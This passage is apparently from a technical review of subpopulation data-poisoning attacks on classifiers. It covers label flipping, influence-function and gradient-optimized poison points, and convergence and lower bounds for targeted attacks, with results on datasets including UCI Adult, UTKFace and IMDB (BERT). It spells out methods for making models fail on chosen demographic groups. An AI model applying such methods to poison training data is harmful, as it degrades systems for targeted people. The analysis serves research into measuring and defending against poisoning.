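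The poison counts reported for these attacks can also be misleading. Jagielski and colleagues attribute the 66.7 points of damage on UCI Adult to 48 poison points, but 48 is the average size of the worst-hit cluster. At α = 2, such an attack would take about 97 poison points.

### When more poison did less damage

On UCI Adult, the damage to the worst FeatureMatch group fell from 46.7 points at α = 1 to 25.0 at α = 2, even though the attacker added twice as much poison. Jagielski and colleagues attribute this to non-convex loss functions. With a convex loss, gradient descent moves toward the lowest loss wherever it starts. A network with a hidden layer usually has a non-convex loss with many local minima, and changing the training data can lead gradient descent to a different one. The model trained at α = 2 may therefore be a different solution rather than a more damaged version of the model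 trained at α = 1.

A short argument shows why a convex loss would behave better. Let *L* be the loss on the clean data, let *L*ₚ be the loss on a fixed set of poison points, and suppose that raising α simply gives those points more weight. Let θ(α) be the parameters that minimise *L* + α*L*ₚ. For a higher rate α′, each of θ(α) and θ(α′) is at least as good as the other at its own rate. Adding those two inequalities gives

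$$(\alpha' - \alpha)\,\bigl[L_p(\theta(\alpha')) - L_p(\theta(\alpha))\bigr] \le 0$$

More weight on the poison therefore never makes the model fit the false labels worse, as long as training finds the true minimum. Training can be expected to get close to that minimum when the loss is convex, but may not when it is non-convex. The argument concerns the loss on the poison points, so errors on new group members could still fluctuate a little. It fits the results on UTKFace, where training only the last layer gives a convex problem and damage never fell as α rose. Jagielski and colleagues report the same pattern for all their convex models.

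Noise and saturation probably explain some of the irregularity on UCI Adult too. The four FeatureMatch groups after the worst one average about 10, 15 and 18 points at the three rates, a steady rise. In their 2019 experiments, Jagielski and colleagues tried six poisoning rates from 1/3 to 2 and averaged three training runs. Mean damage to the six worst clusters was 31.0 points at the lowest rate and 42.7 at α = 1, then moved between 38.8 and 42.5 at the higher rates. This looks more like a ceiling with noise around it than a real decline.

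### The weak results on film reviews

On IMDB, the attack caused less than 5 points of damage in every tested cluster until α reached 2, and even then the five worst-hit clusters averaged only 6.1 points. The damage was low partly because Jagielski and colleagues attacked only a sample of clusters, on which the model had low, medium or high confidence, since training BERT takes so long. The table may therefore be missing the most vulnerable clusters.

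The model was also harder to poison because most of BERT's layers stayed fixed, which limited its ability to learn a separate rule for one cluster. The attack did much better when all the layers could change. The task may matter too. Reviews of horror films and romances differ in subject, but "boring" is a criticism in both, so true labels on thousands of other reviews would counteract the false labels in the cluster. Jagielski and colleagues did not test this last explanation.

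### How much harm falls outside the group

The next table gives the average collateral damage, in percentage points, from the attacks on the five worst-hit clusters at α = 1. It includes the larger models, in which training adjusted every layer.

| Models | CIFAR-10 | UCI Adult | UTKFace | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.3 | −0.29 |
| Larger | 1.3 | not tested | 2.9 | 0.53 |

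These rates are low compared with the target damage. On CIFAR-10 with the smaller model, target damage averaged 32.7 points and collateral damage 1.4 points, a ratio of about 23. However, the average attack added more errors outside the group than inside it, because the group was so small. Each attack targeted one of five clusters, which averaged about 0.5% of the training images. That share corresponds to some 48 of the 10,000 test images, so the average attack added about 16 errors inside the group and about 140 outside it.

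So most of the additional mistakes fell on images the attacker was not targeting, and the attack is less precisely targeted than it appears from the percentages. Some of the 140 may be ordinary variation between training runs, which would also explain the negative figure for IMDB. A developer with no clean model for comparison could easily mistake a 1.5-point drop in overall accuracy for such variation, so the attack may still go unnoticed.

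In the 2019 experiments, ClusterMatch did more damage to its target groups than FeatureMatch, with slightly more collateral damage. Over the six worst groups, collateral damage was at most 2.4 points for ClusterMatch and 1.4 for FeatureMatch.

### Who was harmed

The FeatureMatch attacks show that label flipping can work against groups an attacker might want to harm. On UCI Adult at α = 2, the model's accuracy fell by 14.7 percentage points on Black women with a high-school education, the group in the opening example. On UTKFace, accuracy fell most on Latino and Middle Eastern people over 60, from 100% to 60%. It fell by 15.2 percentage points on White people aged 30 to 45.

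The fall to 60% is the most striking of these figures but probably the least reliable. UTKFace puts Latino and Middle Eastern people in a category called "Others", which has 1,692 images against 10,078 of white people, according to *Reducing Racial Bias in Facial Age Prediction using Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2021). Only some of the 1,692 show people over 60, and only some of those are in the test set. *DBFed* (2023) excludes the category because it is too small and badly labelled and adds a lot of randomness to results. The damage was also exactly 40.0 points at all three poisoning rates, which would happen if the group had only five test images and the model got the same two wrong each time. With five images, a 95% confidence interval for the group's true error rate would run from about 5% to 85%. The smaller loss among white people aged 30 to 45 is better evidence that the attack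 works on demographic groups, because that group has many more images.

In 2019, Jagielski and colleagues found that five of the six groups most vulnerable to FeatureMatch attacks consisted of white men with little education, while the sixth consisted of highly educated white women. The poisoned model overestimated the men's incomes and underestimated the women's. The researchers interpreted this as a sign that the dataset was biased towards white men and against women. The direction of the errors doesn't show this, because flipping the labels of a mostly low-income group can only push predictions upwards. The groups' vulnerability is more informative, but white people also make up most of the dataset, so they probably supplied many of the groups large enough to include.

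### What "worst-hit" leaves out

Jagielski and colleagues ranked the groups by the same test damage that they reported, so a group could reach the top by chance as well as by being vulnerable. If the poisoned model has a true error rate of 20% in each of 20 groups, and each group has ten test members, there is a 49% chance that at least one group will have a measured error rate of 50% or more. With 100 groups, the chance is 96%.

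Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined this problem for comparisons of accuracy between demographic groups. They showed that common measures, including those based on the best and worst groups, exaggerate the true differences, most of all when groups are small. For the variance between groups, the exaggeration has a simple form. If μ is the list of true rates, *Y* the list of measured ones, *K* the number of groups and σₖ² the sampling variance in group *k*, then

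$$\mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(Y)] = \text{Var}(\mu) + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\sigma_k^2$$

For a group with ten test members and an error rate of 20%, σₖ² is 0.2 × 0.8 / 10 = 0.016. The measured error rates of such groups would therefore have a standard deviation of almost 13 percentage points, even if their true rates were identical. UCI Adult is prone to this problem because some of its combinations of race and gender contain fewer than 50 people, as Lum and colleagues note.

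Several of the figures for single groups may come from very few test examples. On UTKFace, for instance, 22.2% and 55.6% match two ninths and five ninths. Kulkarni and colleagues were stricter about small groups and set aside their results for patients over 80, who had only 50 X-rays in the test set.

The averages over ten groups are safer, though not free of the problem. On CIFAR-10 an average cluster has 250 training images, but the ten worst-hit had about 112, and small clusters are more likely to rank high by chance. For a rough estimate of the effect, suppose that the clean and poisoned models differ in correctness on a fifth of the test images, equally often in each direction, and that a cluster has 50 to 100 test images. Chance alone would then raise the average of the ten highest out of 100 clusters by 8 to 11 points. The reported 29.7 points at α = 1 and 41.8 at α = 2 are far above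 that, so the attack clearly works, but the 13.6 points at α = 0.5 are not far above it. Ranking the clusters on one half of the test set and measuring damage on the other half would remove this inflation.

The low poisoning rate is the more interesting test because the attack has to mislead the model against the majority of the group's labels. At α = 2, at least two thirds of the labels in a group with one true label are false, so a learner that predicts the false label is only following its data. Anyone who looked at the group's training examples would see that most were wrong. At α = 0.5, the true labels still outnumber the false ones by two to one. The 2019 experiments suggest that the attack can sometimes work even then. Ten poison points, about 0.13% of the training set, lowered accuracy on a cluster of 30 people from 100% to 63.6%, though this too was one of the worst-hit clusters.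 *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) reports that 48 flipped labels made a model take 95.7% of trucks for cars while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

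## Optimizing the poison points with influence functions and gradients

Label flipping copies genuine inputs, so the attacker chooses the label of each poison point but not its features. With images, the attacker can change the features too, and each poison point may then do more damage. Logistic regression, a simple classifier with one weight per feature, shows why. It multiplies each feature by its weight, adds the results into a score *s*, and gives label 1 the probability *p* = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). For an input *x* with label *y*, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

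$$\nabla_w \ell = (p - y)\,x$$

Training moves the weights in the direction opposite to the gradient. The label affects only the gradient's first factor. If *p* is 0.73, that factor is −0.27 for label 1 and 0.73 for label 0, so flipping the label from 1 to 0 reverses the gradient and makes it 2.7 times as long. The second factor is the input, which the attacker can change to lengthen the gradient further or concentrate it on the weights that matter most for the group.

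Jagielski and colleagues start from label-flipped images and adjust the pixels, keeping the wrong labels. They require only that each pixel stays between 0 and 255, so the altered images may look odd. They tried this only on photographs, because the method needs features that vary continuously, unlike marital status in the income data or the words in a text.

### The influence function

The attacker has to predict how changing a poison point will affect the trained model, and retraining for every candidate would take far too long. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) avoids this retraining by using influence functions, a tool from statistics that estimates how the trained parameters would change if one training point counted slightly more.

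Let *R*(θ) be the average loss on the *n* clean training points, and let θ̂ be the clean model's parameters, which minimise *R*. Now add a point *z* with a small weight ε, so that training minimises *R*(θ) + εℓ(*z*, θ). The minimum moves by some amount Δ. The gradient at the new minimum is zero, and for a small ε it is approximately

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta) + H\Delta + \varepsilon\,\nabla_\theta \ell(z,\hat\theta) \approx 0$$

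*H* is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of *R*, which measures how fast the gradient changes as the parameters move. The first term is zero because θ̂ already minimises *R*. Solving for Δ gives

$$\Delta \approx -\varepsilon\, H^{-1}\nabla_\theta \ell(z,\hat\theta)$$

Adding one ordinary training point corresponds to ε = 1/*n*. To find the effect on a test input *t*, multiply Δ by the gradient of the loss on *t*. The attacker wants to know how this effect depends on the features *x* of the poison point, and so differentiates once more. Leaving out the constant 1/*n*, the result is

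$$-\,\nabla_\theta \ell(t,\hat\theta)^{\top}\; H^{-1}\; \nabla_x\nabla_\theta \ell(z,\hat\theta)$$

The first term, the test gradient, is the direction of parameter change that raises the loss on *t* fastest. The last term, the mixed derivative, measures how each pixel of the poison point affects that point's gradient. The inverse Hessian between them accounts for the rest of the training data, and Koh and Liang describe it as measuring the other points' "resistance". In directions where the clean data vary little, the curvature is low and few clean points counteract the change, so the same gradient moves the parameters further.

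The product is a list with one number per pixel. Koh and Liang moved each pixel a small step in the direction given by the sign of its number, retrained the model, and repeated this 100 times. They used a network that classified images as dogs or fish, and trained only its last layer, on 1,800 images. They attacked each test image separately. Altering one training image, too slightly to see, flipped the prediction on 335 of 591 test images (57%), and altering ten flipped all but one.

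To attack a group instead of one input, the attacker replaces the test gradient with its average over a set *A* of group members:

$$G = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t \in A}\nabla_\theta \ell(t,\hat\theta)$$

The rest of the formula stays the same, and the same product of *G* and the inverse Hessian can be used for every poison point. Koh and Liang had already averaged the loss over 30 pictures of Koh's dog, and altering one training image flipped the model's predictions on 16 of them. That was still a targeted attack, because they measured success on the same 30 pictures. Jagielski and colleagues instead take *A* from the auxiliary dataset and test on group members that the attack never used.

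The Hessian makes the method computationally demanding. It has one entry for every pair of parameters, or about 64 million entries for a last layer with 8,000 parameters and 18 quadrillion for a network with 134 million. Koh and Liang avoid writing it out by approximating its inverse times a gradient through many small calculations, each taking about as long as computing a gradient. Jagielski and colleagues found that these calculations still took up most of the running time.

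### A cheaper version

Gradient optimization, which Jagielski and colleagues proposed, avoids the Hessian by assuming that the poisoned model is a single gradient step away from the clean one. With *n*ₚ poison points,

$$\theta_{new} = \theta_{old} - \frac{\eta}{n+n_p}\left[\sum_{\text{clean}}\nabla_\theta \ell + \sum_{\text{poison}}\nabla_\theta \ell\right]$$

The attacker cannot change the clean sum. The part of the change in the group's loss that depends on the poison is therefore

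$$-\frac{\eta}{n+n_p}\; G^{\top}\sum_{\text{poison}}\nabla_\theta \ell$$

The product in this expression, called the alignment score, is large when the poison gradients are long and point in the same direction as the group gradient.

The labels in *G* determine whether the attacker should maximise or minimise this score. If the group carries the wrong labels that the attacker wants the model to predict, the attacker must maximise the score to lower the loss on those labels. If the group carries its true labels, the attacker must minimise the score to raise the loss. Jagielski and colleagues print an objective that maximises the score, which is correct if the group carries the attacker's labels. However, they describe the aim as increasing the loss on the target data, which suggests true labels, and with true labels their objective would make the model better on the group.

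Differentiating the score with respect to the pixels gives the influence formula with the identity matrix in place of the Hessian. Gradient optimization thus treats every parameter direction as equally easy to move in. Koh and Liang's formula has a minus sign because they use true labels and want the loss to rise.

Suppose a logistic model has weights (1, 0) and the attacker wants it to label a group point at (1, 2) as 0. The point's score *s* is 1, so *p* is 0.731, and the group gradient with label 0 is 0.731 × (1, 2), or (0.73, 1.46). The attacker compares two poison points, both with label 0. The first is a copy of the group point, as in label flipping, and the second has a larger second feature. The last column shows the effect of one step with η = 0.1 along the poison gradient alone.

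| Poison point | Its gradient | Alignment score | Group point's probability of label 1 after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (0.73, 1.46) | 2.7 | 65% |
| (1, 4) | (0.73, 2.92) | 4.8 | 58% |

The altered point lowers the probability from 73% to 58%, about twice the drop that the copy causes. If the attacker had computed *G* with the true label 1, the two scores would have been −1.0 and −1.8, and maximising *G* would have favoured the copy, which is the weaker poison point.

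In the same example, the Hessian separates two cases that gradient optimization cannot distinguish. Suppose first that the curvature is 1 for the first weight and only 0.1 for the second, because the clean inputs hardly vary in their second feature. Dividing by the curvature changes the scores of (1, 2) and (1, 4) to about 22 and 43, so moving from the first point to the second almost doubles the estimated effect. If the two curvatures are swapped, the scores are 7.5 and 9.6, and the same move adds less than 30%.

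The alignment score also overrates extreme inputs. A poison point at (1, 100) has an alignment score of about 107, forty times that of the copy. But if the first weight stays at 1, lowering the second to −0.1 gives this point a score *s* of −9, which fits its false label almost perfectly. Its gradient then nearly vanishes, while the group point's score has fallen only from 1 to 0.8, so the group point is still classified correctly. The influence function can overrate these inputs too, because it also describes only what happens close to the clean model. Koh and Liang avoid some of this error by retraining after each small change.

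### Results on faces

Jagielski and colleagues compared the methods on ten groups in UTKFace. They used the small VGG-16 model, with only the last layer trained, and the large one, with all layers trained. The table gives the average target damage in percentage points.

| Model and method | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, label flipping | 3.2 | 8.4 | 12.2 |
| Small, gradient optimization | 4.9 | 15.5 | 20.6 |
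| Small, influence function | 23.8 | 38.6 | 35.2 |
| Large, label flipping | 13.4 | 23.5 | 31.8 |
| Large, gradient optimization | 13.1 | 18.2 | 18.5 |

Changing the pixels clearly helped on the small model. Gradient optimization nearly doubled the damage at α = 1, and the influence function more than doubled it again. At α = 0.5, the influence function did about twice as much damage as label flipping at α = 2, with a quarter of the poison. All methods attacked the same ten groups, which were not the ten that label flipping damaged most, so the choice of groups probably explains little of the difference. The comparison covers only damage to the target groups. Jagielski and colleagues measured low collateral damage for label flipping, but this may not hold for the optimized points because neither method's objective penalises errors outside the group.

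The influence attack took 5.4 hours on average, against about 40 seconds for gradient optimization. The influence attack ran for 250 iterations and gradient optimization for 50, so each iteration of the influence attack took roughly a hundred times as long. The influence attack also did more than twice the damage, so an attacker with one victim in mind might well accept the longer running time.

On the large model, gradient optimization took about 55 seconds and did less damage than label flipping, which leaves the images unchanged. At α = 2, it did 18.5 points of damage, compared with 31.8 for label flipping. The influence attack did not complete its first iteration within five minutes, which implied more than a day per attack, and Jagielski and colleagues stopped there. They therefore did not establish whether it would also have failed on the large model.

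### Why the estimates fail on deep networks

Jagielski and colleagues attribute the failure to a known weakness of influence functions. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) estimated the effect of removing single training points, then checked the estimates by retraining without those points. They measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 when the estimates rank the points in the same order as retraining does and 0 when the two rankings are unrelated.

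For a tiny network on a dataset of flower measurements, the correlation was 0.97 with weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) and 0.51 without it. It fell from 0.82 to 0.56 as the network's width increased from 8 units to 50. On handwritten digits, it was 0.87 for a network with 2,600 parameters and 0.22 for ResNet-50, which has 50 layers. On ImageNet, it was below 0.15.

Several of the derivation's assumptions fail in deep networks. The loss is not convex, so retraining can end at a different minimum. Without weight decay, the Hessian may have no inverse. Basu and colleagues found in their experiments that curvature grew with network depth, which makes an approximation around the old parameters less accurate. They found that the usual methods of approximating the inverse Hessian also added error.

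Some of the poor agreement comes from the check itself. On ImageNet, Basu and colleagues trained the original model for two more passes over the full data, removing nothing, and the loss on one test image fell by 0.679. Such drift can easily hide the effect of one image among 1.2 million. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) re-examined the earlier experiments and questioned how the estimates were validated. Agreement also declined unevenly with network size. On CIFAR-10, VGG networks with 13 and 14 layers still reached about 0.6, and VGG-16 is only slightly deeper.

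Fragile influence estimates therefore only partly explain the failure on the large model. Gradient optimization does not use an inverse Hessian, so errors in approximating one cannot explain its failure. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) also describes a related method that works well on deep networks. It too aligns poison gradients with a target gradient, using a fixed clean model and no Hessian. Slightly altering 0.1% of the training images made a ResNet-34 trained from scratch on ImageNet misclassify chosen images.

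Geiping and colleagues use several safeguards that gradient optimization lacks. They compute the target gradient with the attacker's label, which determines its sign, and they match only its direction. In the logistic example, matching directions would favour the copy at (1, 2), whose gradient points in exactly the same direction as the group's, over the copy at (1, 4), whose gradient is longer. They also start from several random perturbations and keep the best, and they crop and shift the images at every step so that the poison does not depend on exact pixel positions.

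Another possible cause is that the attacker optimizes the images on their own model. In the small model, every layer except the last comes unchanged from a public network, so the attacker's and victim's models process an image almost identically. In the large model, all layers change during training, so pixels tuned on the attacker's network may have little effect on the victim's. A flexible network might also learn the altered images as exceptions without changing its predictions on natural ones. Jagielski and colleagues did not test these explanations.

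### Influence estimates since then

Influence functions can now be computed for large models. *A Dual Representation of Influence Functions for Linearizable Models* (2026) describes how better approximations of the inverse Hessian extended them to vision transformers with 300 million parameters and then, in 2023, to language models with 52 billion. The language model work used EK-FAC, which approximates the Hessian layer by layer. The model on which the influence attack failed has 134 million parameters, well within this range.

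More recently, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) improved accuracy with *MAGIC*, which computes the influence function exactly by differentiating through every step of the training run, instead of approximating the curvature at its end. They removed random 1% subsets of the training data and compared the predicted losses with the actual ones. For a small ResNet on CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.96, against 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a two-billion-parameter language model, it was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing. Computing a gradient through the training run takes about as much computation as training the model, according to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026).

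This is less useful to an attacker than to a developer, for two reasons. The predictions apply to one training run, with its starting parameters and order of examples, which an outsider rarely knows. Ilyas and Engstrom suggest averaging over several runs, which multiplies the computation required. The training must also be smooth, meaning that small changes in the data have predictable effects, and many standard training recipes don't meet this condition. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) likewise finds that whether the estimates are valid depends on the training recipe, which the victim chooses.

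When an attacker knows the training process, optimizing the poison through the whole training run is very effective. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) reports an attack that poisoned 2.5% of CIFAR-10 and cut a model's overall accuracy by 14 percentage points, while the best earlier attack cut it by less than one point. This was an availability attack, and the attacker had the training set and had adjusted the training to be smooth. The result still shows that optimized poison can work on deep networks.

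In *Infusion*, Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026) returned to Koh and Liang's idea of editing training images, this time using EK-FAC. In each of 2,000 experiments, they edited 100 of 45,000 CIFAR-10 images to make a small ResNet assign a test image to a chosen class. The chosen class became the top prediction in 37% of cases, up from 10% before the edits. They tried all ten classes for each test image, so the initial 10% are the cases where the model already predicted the chosen class. In the other cases, the prediction changed to the chosen class about 30% of the time.

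That result came from retraining for only a single pass over the data, starting from a late version of the clean model. The poisoned model therefore stayed close to the one for which Rosser and colleagues had computed the influences. The poison transferred only weakly between two kinds of network, and the attack worked poorly when the model was very confident. The effects were even smaller on language models. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes that these effects fade with longer training and that influence estimates for language models often match the results of real interventions poorly.

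The basic method can also misjudge groups of poison points, because it adds up each point's separate effect, and a hundred similar images can change a model in ways that no single image would. *Under the Influence* (2026) describes influence functions as prone to missing these group effects and highly sensitive to randomness in retraining. Investigators face the same limits when they try to trace a failure to the poison points that caused it. *Delta-Influence* reports that EK-FAC and another leading method often fail to identify those points.

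The newer work suggests that the failure on the large face model was due to one crude method, not to some protection in deep networks. But *Infusion* attacked single images, and the metagradient attack aimed to reduce overall accuracy. Neither study measured damage to unseen members of a natural group, so it is unknown how much these tools would improve a subpopulation attack.

### Using clusters to choose targets

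*Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) finds that the success of targeted attacks varies substantially from one target input to another. An attacker who needs some set of images to fail, but does not mind which, can therefore improve the attack by choosing images that are easier to target, in addition to optimizing the poison points.

Similar images should be easier to attack together because their gradients point in similar directions. Suppose 30 images have gradients of equal length, and let *c* be the average cosine between pairs of them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. A parameter step along their average gradient then affects each image, on average, by a fraction

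$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{30} + \tfrac{29}{30}\,c}$$

of what a step of the same size tailored to that image would achieve. The fraction is 0.18 when *c* is 0 and 0.72 when *c* is 0.5.

Jagielski and colleagues first tested this with Koh and Liang's influence attack. From a public collection of cat and dog pictures, they took ten random sets of 30 dogs and ten sets each drawn from a single ClusterMatch cluster. They attacked each set by altering one training point. The five most successful attacks on clustered sets made the model misclassify an average of 60% of their targets, compared with 24% for the five most successful on random sets. Successful attacks took about 250 iterations (30 minutes) on clustered sets and 380 (45 minutes) on random ones.

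This evidence is thin because it comes from only ten sets of each kind. The best attack succeeded completely in both conditions, so the other four of the top five averaged 50% for clustered sets and 5% for random ones. Three complete successes in the top five for clustered sets and one for random sets would produce nearly the same averages. Jagielski and colleagues also compare their 250 iterations with the 2,000 used for the pictures of Koh's dog, but they acknowledge that their own dog pictures were easier to attack, which the results for the random sets confirm.

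In a larger test with Witches' Brew, they ran 24 attacks on sets of 30 CIFAR-10 images from one cluster and 24 on sets of 30 random images from one class. Each attack altered 500 training images, and they averaged its results over eight trained models.

| Choice of targets | Best attack | Five best | Ten best | All 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random images of one class | 30.0% | 15.3% | 11.4% | 7.2% |
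| One cluster | 95.1% | 38.2% | 26.4% | 13.4% |

Clustering raised the average share of misclassified targets from 7.2% to 13.4%, but the gain was very uneven. The averages imply that the 14 least successful attacks misclassified about 4% of their targets whether the targets were clustered or random. The best attack accounts for over 40% of the total improvement. Most clusters were therefore no easier to attack than random images, and an attacker would have to find one of the few that were.

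## Why some groups are easier to poison than others

Label flipping did far more damage to some groups than to others, but part of this difference may come from the attack itself. Label flipping can add poison points that have little effect, so a group that loses little accuracy may be hard to attack, or it may be vulnerable to better-chosen points. A fair comparison of groups requires an attack that uses close to the smallest possible number of poison points.

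### Steering training towards a chosen model

Suya and colleagues built such an attack by splitting the problem in two. The attacker first chooses a target model, which already misclassifies the group, and then looks for poison points that make training end close to it. The search adds one point at a time:

1. Train a model on the clean data and the poison points found so far (none at the start).
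2. Among all permitted inputs and labels, find the point with the largest loss gap, meaning its loss under the current model minus its loss under the target model.
3. Add that point and return to step 1.

The attacker stops when the model gets enough of the group wrong, or when the largest gap in loss between the current model and the target model falls below a chosen threshold. A good poison point has a large gap, not just a high loss. Fitting a point with a loss of 3.0 under the current model and 2.8 under the target model would barely bring the two models closer. A point with losses of 1.5 and 0.1 is better because the target model fits it well and the current model doesn't.

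To find a target model, Suya and colleagues trained candidates on data with flipped labels, varying how many examples they flipped and how often they repeated them. Their attack then tries to reproduce the target model with fewer poisoned examples.

### Why the attack converges

Let *L*(θ; *D*) be the total loss of a model with parameters θ on the clean training set *D*. Let θ̂ be the clean model's parameters, θ* the target model's, and *g*ₜ the largest loss gap at step *t*. After *T* poison points, the sequence of current models has incurred the clean model's loss on *D*, plus the loss of each current model on the point chosen against it. The target model incurs its own loss on *D* and on the same points. In online learning, the regret *r*(*T*) is the most by which such a sequence can do worse than the best single model picked in hindsight. The target model is one such single model, so

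$$L(\hat\theta; D) - L(\theta^*; D) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t \;\le\; r(T)$$

Rearranging and dividing by *T* gives a limit on the average gap, and the smallest gap can't exceed the average. Suya and colleagues' bound has the same form:

$$\min_t g_t \;\le\; \frac{r(T) + L(\theta^*; D) - L(\hat\theta; D)}{\kappa\, T}$$

The constant κ accounts for the penalty on large parameters, which the short argument above leaves out. If the loss is convex and smooth enough, and the penalty is strongly convex, the regret grows only logarithmically with *T*. The right-hand side then shrinks towards zero, so the attack eventually gets arbitrarily close to the target model. The full proof includes another term for the difference in penalty between the two models, and its guarantee applies only to the best model among the *T* steps, which may not be the last.

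The number of poison points an attacker needs depends on *L*(θ*; *D*) − *L*(θ̂; *D*), the difference between the target model's loss and the clean model's loss on the clean data. An attacker needs few poison points to reach a target model that fits the clean data almost as well as the clean model does.

### The fewest points that could work

Suya and colleagues also derived a lower bound. Training ends at the target model only if no rival model has a lower loss on the clean and poisoned data together. Any rival θ that fits the clean data better starts with an advantage of *L*(θ*; *D*) − *L*(θ; *D*). Each poison point can reduce that advantage by, at most, the largest loss gap between the two models. Leaving out the penalty again, the number of poison points *n*ₚ must satisfy

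$$n_p \;\ge\; \frac{L(\theta^*; D) - L(\theta; D)}{\max_{x,y}\,[\ell(\theta; x, y) - \ell(\theta^*; x, y)]}$$

If the rival's advantage is 300 and no point has a gap above 2, the attacker needs at least 150 points. The inequality holds for every rival, so the attacker can try many and keep the highest bound. Each intermediate model that the attack produces is a suitable rival.

The bound applies to every attack that aims at exactly this target model. An attacker who only wants the model to fail on the group might need less poison by aiming at a different target model.

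### Comparison with the KKT attack

The best earlier attack of this kind was the KKT attack, which Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) introduced in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. It also starts from a chosen target model, but it solves for all the poison at once. At a minimum of the loss the gradients sum to zero, so the attacker looks for poison points that satisfy

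$$\sum_{\text{clean}} \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta^*) + \sum_{\text{poison}} \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta^*) = 0$$

The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker condition is the first-order condition for a minimum. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang proved that for the usual two-class linear models, two distinct poison points, one for each class and repeated as often as necessary, can do whatever a more varied set can. The attack therefore searches for only two points. The attacker must choose the number of copies beforehand and rerun the search to try a different number.

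Suya and colleagues compared the attacks on the income data, using logistic regression and a linear support vector machine (SVM). A linear SVM separates two classes with a straight line, or its equivalent in more dimensions. Its hinge loss is zero for points on the correct side that are far enough from the line, and grows steadily as points get closer to the line or move further onto the wrong side. For each model, they attacked three low-income clusters and chose target models that misclassified every member. They ran their own attack until the poisoned model came within a set distance of the target model, then gave the KKT attack the same number of poisoning points. The table shows the percent accuracy that remained on each cluster.

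| Model and cluster | Full number of points | KKT, 60% of points | Suya and colleagues, 60% | KKT, all points | Suya and colleagues, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, first | 1,866 | 14.9 | 35.6 | 15.4 | 0.5 |
| SVM, second | 2,097 | 2.8 | 0.7 | 6.9 | 0.0 |
| SVM, third | 2,163 | 34.3 | 12.1 | 20.3 | 0.3 |
| Logistic, first | 2,005 | 46.7 | 15.9 | 24.3 | 0.4 |
| Logistic, second | 1,630 | 96.7 | 34.1 | 95.8 | 0.5 |
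| Logistic, third | 2,428 | 89.8 | 5.8 | 60.2 | 0.6 |

The new attack beats the KKT attack in every comparison that uses all the poisoning points, but the new attack's own stopping rule set the number of points, which favours it. With 60% of the points, the two attacks were about equal on the SVM, with averages of 16% and 17%. The new attack's large advantage is on logistic regression, where the KKT attack has to solve a non-convex problem and often fails.

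For the SVM, the lower bounds were between 86% and 89% of the points used, so no attack could have produced the same models with much less poison. Other models could still achieve the attacker's goal with fewer points. In a separate test with more carefully chosen target models, Suya and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0% on three clusters for each type of model, using 1,179 to 1,649 points. The same number of label-flipped copies left accuracies between 2.8% and 31.4%, so the simple attack caused most of the drop in accuracy. They suggest that flipped labels work well on small groups because the members lie close together. In addition, 53 of the 57 features in this dataset are binary, which leaves little room to improve on the copied inputs.

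These results assume an attacker who has full knowledge of the training and can choose any poison points, which is a much stronger attacker than one who only has an auxiliary dataset. The guarantee also requires a convex loss. The attacks used a lot of poison, between 10% and 16% of the clean training set in the comparison with KKT. The results are more useful for measuring how vulnerable a group is than for showing what a likely attack would look like.

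### Attack difficulty

Rose and colleagues used the attack to measure how hard different groups are to poison. They define attack difficulty as the smallest number of poison points found to make a model misclassify at least half of the group, divided by the size of the clean training set. A difficulty of 0.05 in a training set of 2,000 means 100 poison points. If the group makes up 1% of that set, it has 20 clean members, so the attack uses five poison points for each one, or α = 5.

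Earlier experiments required the model to fail on the whole group, but a few unusual members often decided the result. The 50% threshold avoids this problem, but the resulting difficulty score doesn't measure how hard it would be to make the model fail on nearly everyone in the group.

For each group, Rose and colleagues generated target models with error rates from 50% to 100% on the group, then attacked in three phases. They first ran Suya and colleagues' attack with these models as targets, then ran it again with the poisoned models from the first phase as targets, and finally tried the KKT attack with five smaller numbers of points. The KKT attack didn't give the best result for any group. The second phase gave the best result for 3,736 of 12,317 groups in artificial data but only three of 2,736 groups in the income data, and Rose and colleagues don't know why.

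The measured difficulty comes from the best attacks found, so the true difficulty may be lower but can't be higher. In most cases the measured difficulty was close to the lowest bound computed for any of the target models. An attack that needs far fewer poisoned points would therefore probably have to start from a target model that wasn't tried.

### Differences between datasets

The artificial datasets have two features, so they can be plotted. Each has two clouds of points, one per class. Rose and colleagues used 13 distances between the clouds and 11 shares of randomly assigned labels, and made ten datasets for each combination, 1,430 in all. They divided every dataset into 16 clusters and treated the points with the negative label in each cluster as a group. They then removed the groups in which the clean model already got at least half the points wrong, which left 12,317.

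Groups were harder to attack, on average, when the classes were far apart and the labels reliable. When the linear SVM's clean accuracy was 70% or less, nearly all groups were easy to attack. In one poorly separated dataset, attacking the hardest group shown took 70 poison points for 2,000 clean ones, or 3.5%. Above 70% accuracy, difficulty varied much more. In one well-separated dataset, attacks on the groups shown took poison points equal to about 5% to 36% of the clean ones.

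When classes are poorly separated, attacks are easy because the clean data do little to constrain the model. The interactive article *Poisoning Attacks and Subpopulation Susceptibility* (Rose, Suya and Evans, 2022) shows an extreme case. One dataset had random labels, 1,037 negative and 963 positive. The clean model classified every input as negative, and a few poison points were enough to change its predictions for a group. The attack might have been much harder with a larger majority of negative labels.

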